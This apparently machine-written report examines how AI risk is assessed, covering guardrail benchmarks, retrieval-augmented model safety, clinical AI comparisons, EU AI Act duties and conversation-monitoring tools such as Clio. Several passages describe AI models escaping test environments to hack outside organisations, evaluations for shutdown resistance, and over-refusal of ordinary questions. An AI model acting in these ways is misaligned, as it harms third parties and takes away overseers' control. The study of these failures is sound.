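With their standard instructions, the guardrails missed at least 78% of the unsafe questions and 88% of the unsafe answers. Adding the financial categories made little difference for most guardrails. ShieldGemma caught more but also flagged about a third of the ordinary questions, which would make it useless to a trader. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training had fixed the guardrails' original categories too firmly for new instructions to change them.

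Many of the misses are easy to understand. Nearly every guardrail let through "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the US stock market, which contains nothing violent, hateful or criminal. One general taxonomy, from the industry group MLCommons, accepts specialised advice if it comes with a disclaimer, but that may not satisfy the rules for brokers. A general guardrail might also block a legitimate question, such as an analyst asking whether a company has used child labour, because it treats the topic as forbidden.

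The guardrails also did poorly on content they were built to catch, such as violence, weapons and drugs. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which falls when a guardrail misses unsafe items or raises false alarms, was 0.94 on its developers' own test but 0.34 on the Bloomberg material. ShieldGemma's score fell from 0.83 to 0.55 and AEGIS's from 0.76 to 0.58. Some of the drop may come from different definitions, but the researchers think that explains only a small part of it.

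False alarms matter so much because unsafe questions are rare in ordinary use. Gehrmann and colleagues use an example in which 100 questions in a million are malicious. At the rates in the table, ShieldGemma with the financial categories would catch 35 of those and block about 328,000 legitimate questions, more than 9,000 for each malicious one caught. Llama Guard 3 with its standard instructions would catch 22 and block about 2,000 legitimate questions. The 2,000 is uncertain because it is based on a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which is a single question out of 649.

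Bloomberg's results come from one industry and from guardrails released in 2023 and 2024. Newer guardrails may do better, and red-teamers ask harder questions than most customers. The study is still strong evidence that a guardrail's published score may not hold in a new field.

Gehrmann and colleagues recommend fitting guardrails to each product and combining them with other measures, such as reviewing flagged questions and suspending users who repeatedly trigger alarms. They did not build a tailored guardrail to compare with the general ones. Only one of the two controls tailored to the medical scribe TORTUS, the Shell, clearly helped in real consultations, so tailored guardrails need testing as much as general ones.

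### What added documents do to safety

Adaptation can change a model's safety as well as its accuracy. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), another study from Bloomberg, found that connecting a model to a store of vetted documents often makes it less safe, even though answers based on better material ought to be safer.

The team put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 risk categories without the paragraphs and in all 16 with them. A developer who tested the model only without retrieval would therefore have missed nine of the 16 categories in which it gave unsafe answers in the application.

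Harmful documents explain only a little of this, since 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. Even when all the documents were safe, Llama 3 8B answered unsafely 7.9% of the time and GPT-4o 11.4%, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o without documents. In some cases the models used harmless text for harmful ends, such as turning an article on how to counter climate change denial into a misleading speech supporting denial. In others they drew on their own knowledge, although they were told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not prepare a model for summarising sources, so the model concentrates on being helpful.

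Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested this explanation with more control over the documents. They asked five newer open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows how often each model answered the harmful questions correctly, so lower figures are better.

| Model | No documents | Documents containing the answer | Related documents without it | Unrelated documents |
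|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi 4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The content of the documents mattered most here. Every model answered far more often when the documents contained the answer, even though every document came from Wikipedia. Automated judges also rated how harmful the same responses were. With related documents that lacked the answer, they rated Qwen's responses more harmful than with no documents and Phi's slightly more harmful, while the other three models' ratings were about the same or lower. The finding that harmless documents can make a model unsafe therefore held for only some models.

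The low figures for unrelated documents may not reflect good behaviour. A model told to rely on its documents may decline because they lack the answer, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that this should not count as safety. An and colleagues found a similar problem with an older Gemma model, which seemed safe with documents but also refused 22.2% of harmless questions because it was bad at finding answers in those documents. A deployer who replaced it with a more capable model could lose that apparent safety.

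The developer's results were still useful for comparing models. In the Bloomberg study, the models that were safest without documents were mostly the safest with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 1% when the documents were safe. The newer study found the same for Phi and Llama. But Qwen ranked third of the five without documents and was the least safe when the documents contained the answer, so a deployer who had chosen it based on the first ranking would have underestimated its risk.

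Both studies also left gaps in their coverage of harms that matter to particular applications. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers, and related guardrails missed most financial risks in the other Bloomberg study, so An and colleagues' counts are probably more reliable for general harms than for specialised ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded medical and legal advice because whether it is harmful depends heavily on context. That would be the most important category for a clinic or a law firm. A team like the one behind GOV.UK Chat would have to test its own product, with its own documents, on harmful questions and decide which answers were unacceptable.

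### Further training, tools, images and sound

The Bloomberg figures give a rough idea of how further training can affect safety. One of the 11 models, Zephyr, is a version of Mistral that other developers trained further, and An and colleagues describe its alignment as removed. Without documents, Zephyr answered 38.5% of the harmful questions unsafely, compared with 8.7% and 20.5% for two of Mistral's own versions. The comparison is loose because Zephyr's developers did not start from either of those versions, but it shows why a deployer cannot assume that a model's original safety results still hold after further training. The difference between Mistral's two versions is also a reason to retest after an ordinary update.

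Connected tools raise a similar question, because a search tool also brings outside text into the conversation. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite three studies, from 2025 and 2026, on the loss of safety in agents that can search or retrieve information. One of them, by Yu and colleagues, concluded that the loss depends little on what the agent retrieves. That conflicts with the table above, where the content of the documents made a large difference. Some of the disagreement may arise because an agent decides when to search, then acts on the results over many steps. Whether or not the retrieved content matters, a safety score for a model that only answers questions is weak evidence about the safety of the same model with a browser.

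These experiments on guardrails and documents used only text, and their results may not hold when users upload pictures or speak. Some errors can arise before the model writes anything. If TORTUS transcribed the name of a drug incorrectly, for example, the note and the transcript would contain the same error, so comparing them would not reveal it. An assessor would have to listen to some of the recordings to find such errors.

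Images also affect how people interpret an answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reviews research on apps that help people identify a skin problem from a photograph. The apps were useful, but people tended to fixate on the example pictures the apps displayed. A test of the model's accuracy on photographs would not reveal this, because the example pictures are part of the app. Accuracy can also vary with the kind of image, as it did for MedGemma 1.5.

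### When general models beat clinical tools

The best-known comparison of specialised products with general-purpose models did not find the specialised products safer. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published the study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It compared two AI tools made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

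In *Medicine*, Dennstädt describes the study's three parts for the technology site Heise. The systems answered 500 exam questions from MedQA and completed 500 tasks from HealthBench, which scores answers using physician-written criteria. They also answered 100 questions that doctors at the hospital had asked an AI system in their daily work. Twelve physicians rated those answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

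| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general-purpose models did better in every part, and the five systems ranked in the same order on the exam as in the physicians' ratings. This supports model-level evaluation and seems to contradict the Oxford result, where scores on the same kind of exam predicted little. The likely explanation is that no patient in the NYU study had to describe symptoms or choose among suggestions. Doctors wrote the questions, and other doctors judged the answers.

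Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers of the comparison worried that the general-purpose models had seen the benchmark questions and answers in training, so the NYU team added the doctors' questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved, found that part the most compelling, but said that general-purpose models have an advantage in such ratings because they write more fluently. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann replied that his team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as required.

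Spichak also describes a preprint with the opposite result, which appears to be *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). Its raters put OpenEvidence ahead of newer general-purpose models on accuracy, usefulness, completeness and source quality. The company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physician raters. Among raters who did not already use OpenEvidence, its lead was smaller on every criterion but still clear. It is hard to say which kind of tool gives doctors better answers, because the companies tested in the first study have attacked it and one of them helped run the second.

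Neither result shows which is less risky. Dennstädt reports that the NYU physicians found no significant difference in safety between the systems. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the researchers described the clinical tools as "likely safe for routine use". But 100 questions are too few to find rare dangers. If one answer in 200 were dangerous, a system would have about a 61% chance of giving none in the test. In their comments, the physicians also mentioned omissions relevant to safety, particularly by OpenEvidence and the AI summaries in Google Search, which the study included in this part.

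UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the doctors' questions, while the general-purpose models refused 1% to 3%. Whether refusing more often makes it safer depends on what a doctor does next. A doctor who looks the answer up in a reliable source loses a few minutes, but one who guesses may be worse off than with an imperfect answer. Ratings of answers don't measure what doctors do after a refusal. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

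The study does show that tools made for medicine still need testing. The makers of the clinical tools do not publish their designs or underlying models, as TechTarget notes, so a hospital cannot tell from the documentation what the specialisation has changed. It therefore needs the same evidence for a specialised product as for a general one.

### What the application's own test must add

Suppose a clinic wants to offer symptom advice on its website. It can use public test results to narrow the choice of model, since a model that does badly on medical questions or readily answers harmful requests is unlikely to improve inside a product. It can also rely on the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, because it could not run those tests itself. Everything else it needs to know depends on the product and the patients.

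The clinic should therefore test the finished product, with its own instructions, documents and guardrails, through the same web page that patients will use. Members of the public should take part, and the clinic should record what they decide to do as well as what the chatbot tells them. It also needs a comparison group that uses whatever patients rely on now. In the Oxford study, chatbot users chose the wrong course of action more than half the time, but people with search engines did no better. Without that comparison, the researchers might have blamed the chatbots.

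Testing the guardrail requires both requests that the clinic's own doctors consider unsafe to answer and ordinary questions from patients. The set of ordinary questions has to be large. If the guardrail wrongly blocks one ordinary question in 500, a test with 649 of them would probably find only one or two errors, too few to distinguish it from a guardrail that wrongly blocks twice as many.

Severe failures need a different test, because a random sample may contain very few of the cases that matter. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns an emergency, a test of 1,000 typical conversations will include about one. The clinic can instead write emergency cases, as the researchers did for ChatGPT Health, and have people work through them. If 300 independent attempts produced no dangerous decision, the clinic could be about 95% confident that the failure rate in such emergencies was below 1%. If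 emergencies made up one conversation in 1,000, that would mean fewer than one dangerous decision from an emergency in every 100,000 conversations. This estimate would apply only to the version tested, and the clinic would have to check the share of emergencies once patients started to use the site.

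## Risks that assessment by application misses

The clinic can test its symptom checker thoroughly without learning whether the underlying model could help someone break into a computer network. It has little reason to test for this, since its patients want advice about headaches. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in an application that seems low-risk. The paper cites the list of high-risk uses in the EU AI Act, then still a draft, as an example of a rule based only on the setting in which a model is used. It argues that assessors should judge both the setting and the model.

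### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues propose two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their list of nine capabilities includes attacking computer systems, manipulating people, helping to obtain weapons and building new AI systems. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use such capabilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

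One proposed rule for interpreting evaluation results is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The Codex team estimated how probable each misuse was, but an assessor who follows this rule does not. The rule is reasonable for a model open to millions of strangers, since some of them will probably try to misuse it, but it is more pessimistic for a model that only a few vetted people can use.

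In one test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, Anthropic measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which some participants used a version of the model without the usual safety filters, some used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and some worked without AI. Removing the filters lets testers measure everything the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. The other two groups show how much the new model adds to the help people could already get.

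### Misuse that ignores the stated use

An attacker who gains access to a product need not use it for its intended purpose. Disguised requests got past a narrow assistant in Lei and colleagues' tests, so an attacker could use a furniture shop's writing assistant for purposes the shop never considered.

Attackers may not need to disguise what they are doing, because writing phishing emails could appear on an intake form as "drafting emails". In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe small tests in which language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to each target. The essay also cites an account by Microsoft and OpenAI of their efforts to stop hacking groups from using language models.

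Mythos Preview shows why a list of approved uses can be too weak a control. According to Delaney and colleagues, the model could find and exploit flaws that software makers did not know about. Anthropic gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general commercial release, because wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Finding flaws is a legitimate application that software companies pay people to do, so an assessor who examined only that application might have approved the model for every customer.

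### One fault in many products

When many companies build on one model, they can all inherit the same fault. Suppose any given model has a 5% chance of a particular hidden fault, and 100 companies each build a product. If each company uses a different model, about five products will have the fault, and the chance that all 100 have it is practically zero. If all the companies use the same model, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 products have the fault and a 95% chance that none do. An assessor who examined one product would report the same 5% risk in both cases.

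A failure in hospitals suggests how such a fault could spread, although it involved a task-specific tool. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay also by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software did well in its developer's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Every hospital that relied on the developer's figures would have overestimated the tool in the same way.

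Companies that build on a general-purpose model can also lose access to it suddenly. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours. A deployer using either model would have lost the service that day even if its own product had no faults.

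Direct measurements of one model's fault across many commercial products are harder to find, partly because companies often do not disclose which model they use. This is a good argument for testing the model itself. Its developer can look for the fault once and, if the repair works, remove it from all 100 products. But a bad update can also break all 100, and the order to Anthropic shows how blunt an action aimed at a model can be.

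### Harm that adds up

Some harms are too small for any one deployer to notice. Suppose 2,000 employers shortlist applicants with assistants built on the same model, and a slight bias lowers one group's chance of an interview from 20% to 19%. If each employer has 50 applicants from that group, it would interview 9.5 of them on average instead of 10. No audit of a single employer could detect a difference that small, but across all 2,000 employers, 1,000 people would lose an interview.

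These figures are invented, but researchers have measured a harm with a similar structure on social media. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that true but misleading information did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information did. This shows that a check for false statements can miss most of the damage, although the research concerned social media content in general and does not show that language models caused any of this harm. A model that accurately summarises a news story would pass such a check in every application, even if somebody used thousands of its summaries to mislead people.

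Risk ratings like the Codex index make this problem worse because they treat minor hazards leniently even when they affect many people. Model-level evaluation does not solve it either. Shevlane and colleagues leave out what they call structural risks, which depend heavily on social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. Finding the bias in the hiring example would require combining records from many employers.

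### Before there is an application

A model can do harm while its developer is training it, testing it or using it in-house. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Delaney and colleagues argue that in-house use can be riskier than public use. Models used in-house are often more capable than anything on sale, and they may have access to the company's training systems, security controls and code. Some lack safety filters, and outsiders know little about how staff use them. A model or a dishonest employee could sabotage research, help with an attack, or copy the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it elsewhere.

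A developer can treat some internal uses of a model as ordinary applications. "Writing code for our research team" has a task, users and consequences, so an assessor could run a hazard analysis on it. Testing is harder to assess this way because its purpose is to find out what the model does.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc also reports that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

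The wording of the AI Act has led to a dispute over whether it covers in-house use at all, which Pistillo (2025) considers an open question in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The paper examines two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Yet Article 55 tells providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from the models' "development", as well as from their sale and use. If the exemptions covered everything before release, the word "development" would have little effect. A company could answer that the duty begins only once it has put the model on the market.

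California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans, according to Delaney and colleagues, but a company has to follow whatever plan it publishes.

### When a rule should target the model

Wang and colleagues think that rules aimed at general-purpose models are usually broad but shallow. Writing a children's story and deciding on a loan carry different risks, and almost all they share is the model's technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to measure, but such measures are poor proxies for harm. A limit on computing power could miss a small model used to spread misinformation while applying to a large one used to simulate the climate.

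Companies can also design around such rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and got commercially useful crops that may be at least as risky. A rule based on a crop's effects would have been harder to evade.

They would therefore regulate uses and consequences, and accept rules about the technology only if three conditions hold:

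- Regulating the use or the harm directly is demonstrably impractical.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology or the way someone has configured it.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

Help with biological weapons meets these conditions fairly well, though the first is arguable. Punishing an attacker comes too late, but governments can act earlier without regulating models. Wang and colleagues describe the steps from a person's intention to an idea, genetic data, a live pathogen, and finally its growth, testing and release. Governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and enforce laboratory security. These physical barriers probably still work if AI only makes knowledge easier to get. They would be weaker if a model found a way to make a weapon from materials that nobody controls.

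The second condition requires evidence, which a dangerous-capability evaluation should supply. The virology trial is a better basis for a rule than a count of training operations because it comes closer to measuring what the model contributes to the harm. As for the third condition, testing a model does not hinder legitimate biologists, whereas a model that refused all bioengineering questions would hinder them a great deal. The conditions therefore support mandatory tests and narrow restrictions more strongly than they support a ban on models above a certain size.

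Biased hiring does not meet the first condition. Discrimination law already applies to employers, whatever software they use, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will add duties for hiring systems. The harm is serious but not unique to general-purpose models, since task-specific hiring software can be biased too. Regulators writing a rule for the model would also have to define fair treatment without knowing the job or the applicants.

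The 2,000 employers are the difficult case for this view, because each could pass an audit even though together they account for 1,000 lost interviews. But a regulator could pool the employers' records, find the bias and trace it to the model. The rule could still apply to hiring if employers had to keep the records and say which model they used.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Wang and colleagues, arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. A phishing email can be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model never receives. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by making it refuse to write emails. The better defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which also work on phishing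 emails written by people.

Proponents of assessing risk by application apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They argue that the hard steps are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the weapon, and that most questions about those steps look like ordinary biology. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, and that studying models makes sense when people rely on them for medical or legal advice.

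Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), agreeing with many of their points but objecting to the blanket conclusion. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) makes a similar case in more detail. It describes controls on the training data, the trained model's internal workings, and the finished system's inputs, outputs and actions. Each kind fails in characteristic ways when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them.

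The phishing example is also dated. In 2024 the model wrote one email and had no information beyond it, whereas an AI agent that carries out a whole attack receives the target's address, the result of each attempt and whatever it finds inside the target's systems. The model then has much of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing. That context may still not show whether the target's owner has given permission, which matters because professional security testers take many of the same steps as criminals.

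The two sides disagree less about testing than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to give early warning of new capabilities, such as the ability to automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish. Shevlane and colleagues would call that a dangerous-capability evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers will look hard enough, since a company that finds such a capability and cannot remove it must either withhold the model or admit to releasing it anyway, so they want outsiders to lead the work. Shevlane and colleagues also want external audits, but consider internal testing irreplaceable because the developer knows the model best.

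The remaining disagreement is about what to do with the results. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly use them to strengthen defences elsewhere, whereas Shevlane and colleagues would also let them delay or stop a release. Anthropic did some of both with Mythos Preview, holding it back from general release and giving cybersecurity companies access to it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes alignment as one part of a broad portfolio of defences, and resilience as the most neglected part. A developer could accept both claims and still test its models before release.

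### What the AI Act asks of the most advanced models

The AI Act provides for direct assessment of some models through its rules on systemic risk. The definition in Article 3(65), which the AI Act's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that develop, adapt and use the models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

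Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this category contradicts the Act's approach. Elsewhere the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a general-purpose model has no particular use for which anyone could estimate either. He also objects to the threshold because risk depends on the application, the model's design and the quality of its training, and models below the threshold can be just as risky as those above it. In his account, France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, though Ebers describes the research as independent.

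Ebers is right that the threshold is a poor measure of risk, but it is easier to defend as a way to decide which companies must run expensive tests, because those tests can then examine what the model does. His point about probability is weaker, since even the Codex team, analysing a single product, had to estimate most probabilities. Ebers accepts that risk-based regulation usually needs additional rules, partly because some risks are unknown or impossible to quantify. The duties for advanced models could be rules of that kind, even if the Act's description of them as risk-based is wrong.

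Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against cyberattack (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). These duties address all four kinds of risk to some extent, but each leaves work for whoever assesses the application.

| Risk | What the model's provider must do | What remains for the application |
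|---|---|---|
| Misuse outside the stated use | Test adversarially for dangerous capabilities | Check who can use the product and whether its controls work |
| One fault in many products | Assess risks that can spread across the value chain and report serious incidents | Find out how the fault affects this product's users |
| Harm that adds up | Assess effects on society as a whole | Record small failures that would not count as serious incidents |
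| Harm before an application exists | Assess risks from development, though the scope of this duty is disputed | Nothing until someone proposes a use |

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk excludes some faults that many products share. Weak and strong models both invent legal citations, so this fault is arguably not "specific to" high-impact capabilities, even if it appears in thousands of products. Article 55 places no duties on providers of models without systemic risk. If 500 small companies build on such a model, their own assessments may be the only checks for harm to users, and each covers one product.

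Accumulated harm is also hard for the provider to assess, because it depends on what people do with the model in other companies' products. Delaney and colleagues note that providers may sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they comply, and that signatories are asked to tell the AI Office how people have used the model and are likely to use it. To report this accurately, a provider needs some way to find out how people use the model.

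## Finding out what a model is being used for

The most direct evidence of how people use a model is in their conversations with it. The developer of a popular chatbot has millions of these, too many for staff to read, and users who discuss their health, money or work would not want staff to read them. Developers therefore have language models read the conversations and report only general patterns. The best documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) explains how it works.

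### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with chats from WildChat, a public dataset. In one, a user wants a caption for a social media video on why small local businesses should use video marketing.

1. Summarise. A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for, and leaves out private details. Here it writes that the user wants a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.
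2. Group. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then picks a set of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Label. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description. The caption request falls under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". The model also arranges the groups under broader headings, in this case digital marketing.
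4. Protect privacy. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.
5. Inspect. Analysts browse the groups on a map or a tree, and can colour them by size, language or rate of growth.

In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

To test the whole process, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. Reviewers also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

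These figures are less informative about whether Clio can notice an emerging use, because the team gave it the 20 topics in advance. When Clio had to write its own headings, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". A new use could easily go unnoticed under a heading like that.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes other limits. Clio puts each conversation in only one group, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. It also tends to exaggerate harm, and may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and Clio's open-ended groups to learn what it consists of.

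### What the published studies measured

For OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations and had language models sort one message from each into fixed categories. The largest category was practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health, with 28.8% of the sample according to TechSpot. Over the study period, requests for information grew from 14% to 24% while writing fell from 36% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

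Shares can be misleading when total use is growing fast. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell from 47% to 27%, but the number of work-related messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in the study, which would be about 50 million messages a day at June 2025 volume.

Anthropic's Economic Index reports the company's own measurements of how Claude is used. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) used data from 5 to 12 February. The sample contained one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) instead sampled some conversations every day and began classifying what Claude produces in each one.

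Two other sources are newer. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is a regularly updated dataset that runs to September 2026. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use Clio to study about 250,000 conversations each, without seeing the conversations themselves. One group, at Stanford, measured how often people delegate "consequential" tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

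| Product and period | Sample | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, May 2024 to mid-2025 | About 1.1 million conversations | Practical guidance 28.8%, programming 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9% |
| Claude chat and Cowork (an agent product), spring 2026 | Continuous daily sample | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |
| Claude.ai, April and May 2026 | About 250,000 conversations | Consequential tasks in over half |
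| ChatGPT, second quarter of 2026 | Messages from individual accounts | Images and other media 7.8% |

An assessor cannot simply combine these results, because each study divides up usage differently. The Stanford measure is the most useful for judging risk, since a topic such as "writing" doesn't show what happens if the text is wrong. It is also the least certain, because Claude had to judge how consequential each task was, and Anthropic warns that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

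Studies of narrower groups can provide more detail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, one such study, from November 2026, found that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of 207,049 sessions.

### How large a sample has to be

Large samples can still miss rare uses. If a use occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains it at least once is:

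Chance of appearing = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a use that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

| Conversations sampled | Chance that the use appears | Expected appearances |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |
| 5,000,000 | practically 100% | 50 |

A use can appear in the sample and still go unnoticed, because Clio discards small groups. If the minimum is 50 conversations per group, even a sample of a million would almost certainly not show this use as its own group. Anthropic would need to sample about 6.2 million conversations, for roughly $3,000 at the 2024 price, to have a 95% chance of including 50 examples. Clio would also have to put nearly all of those examples in the same group.

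A use that accounts for one in 100,000 messages can still involve many people. On ChatGPT in June 2025, that would have been about 26,000 messages a day.

Far smaller samples are enough to track common uses. If health advice grew from 1% to 3% of sessions, as in the earlier invented example, a sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about 300 such requests instead of about 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

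The formula assumes that the sample represents the whole period of interest, but a sample from one week may not represent it. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions and seek more emotional support. A developer that sampled only weekdays would underestimate both of these uses.

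### Misuse reports, incidents and complaints

Developers also learn about new uses by investigating abuse. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Companies publish reports on some of these cases, such as the May 2024 OpenAI report on covert influence operations that Tamkin and colleagues cite. Such reports can alert other developers to a kind of misuse, but they don't show how common it is, because each company chooses which cases to investigate and publish.

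A guardrail's false alarms can reveal harmless uses that its designers did not expect. For example, Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who typed in their characters' combat statistics.

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm, largely from the press. They can reveal how a product is used even if its developer publishes nothing, but usually only after someone has been harmed and has connected the harm to AI. Suppose people use a model for some purpose 100,000 times a day, and one use in a million causes serious harm. That would produce one case every ten days on average. If only one case in 20 reached a database, an entry would appear about every 200 days, and an analyst would need several entries to see a pattern.

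Complaints can arrive sooner, but they usually go to the deployer, and the developer may never hear of them. They also come mostly from people who know they have dealt with AI. A rejected job applicant has no reason to complain about a chatbot if they don't know that a manager used one to rank the candidates.

Online posts about AI are another early sign of how people use it, but a poor measure of how common each use is. An analysis of posts on sites such as Reddit and Quora ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues, who found a much smaller share in ChatGPT's messages, think the posts were unrepresentative. People probably write more about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that fixed their grammar. The posts still show that the use exists, which is enough reason to look for it in the conversations.

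### Asking staff about undeclared use

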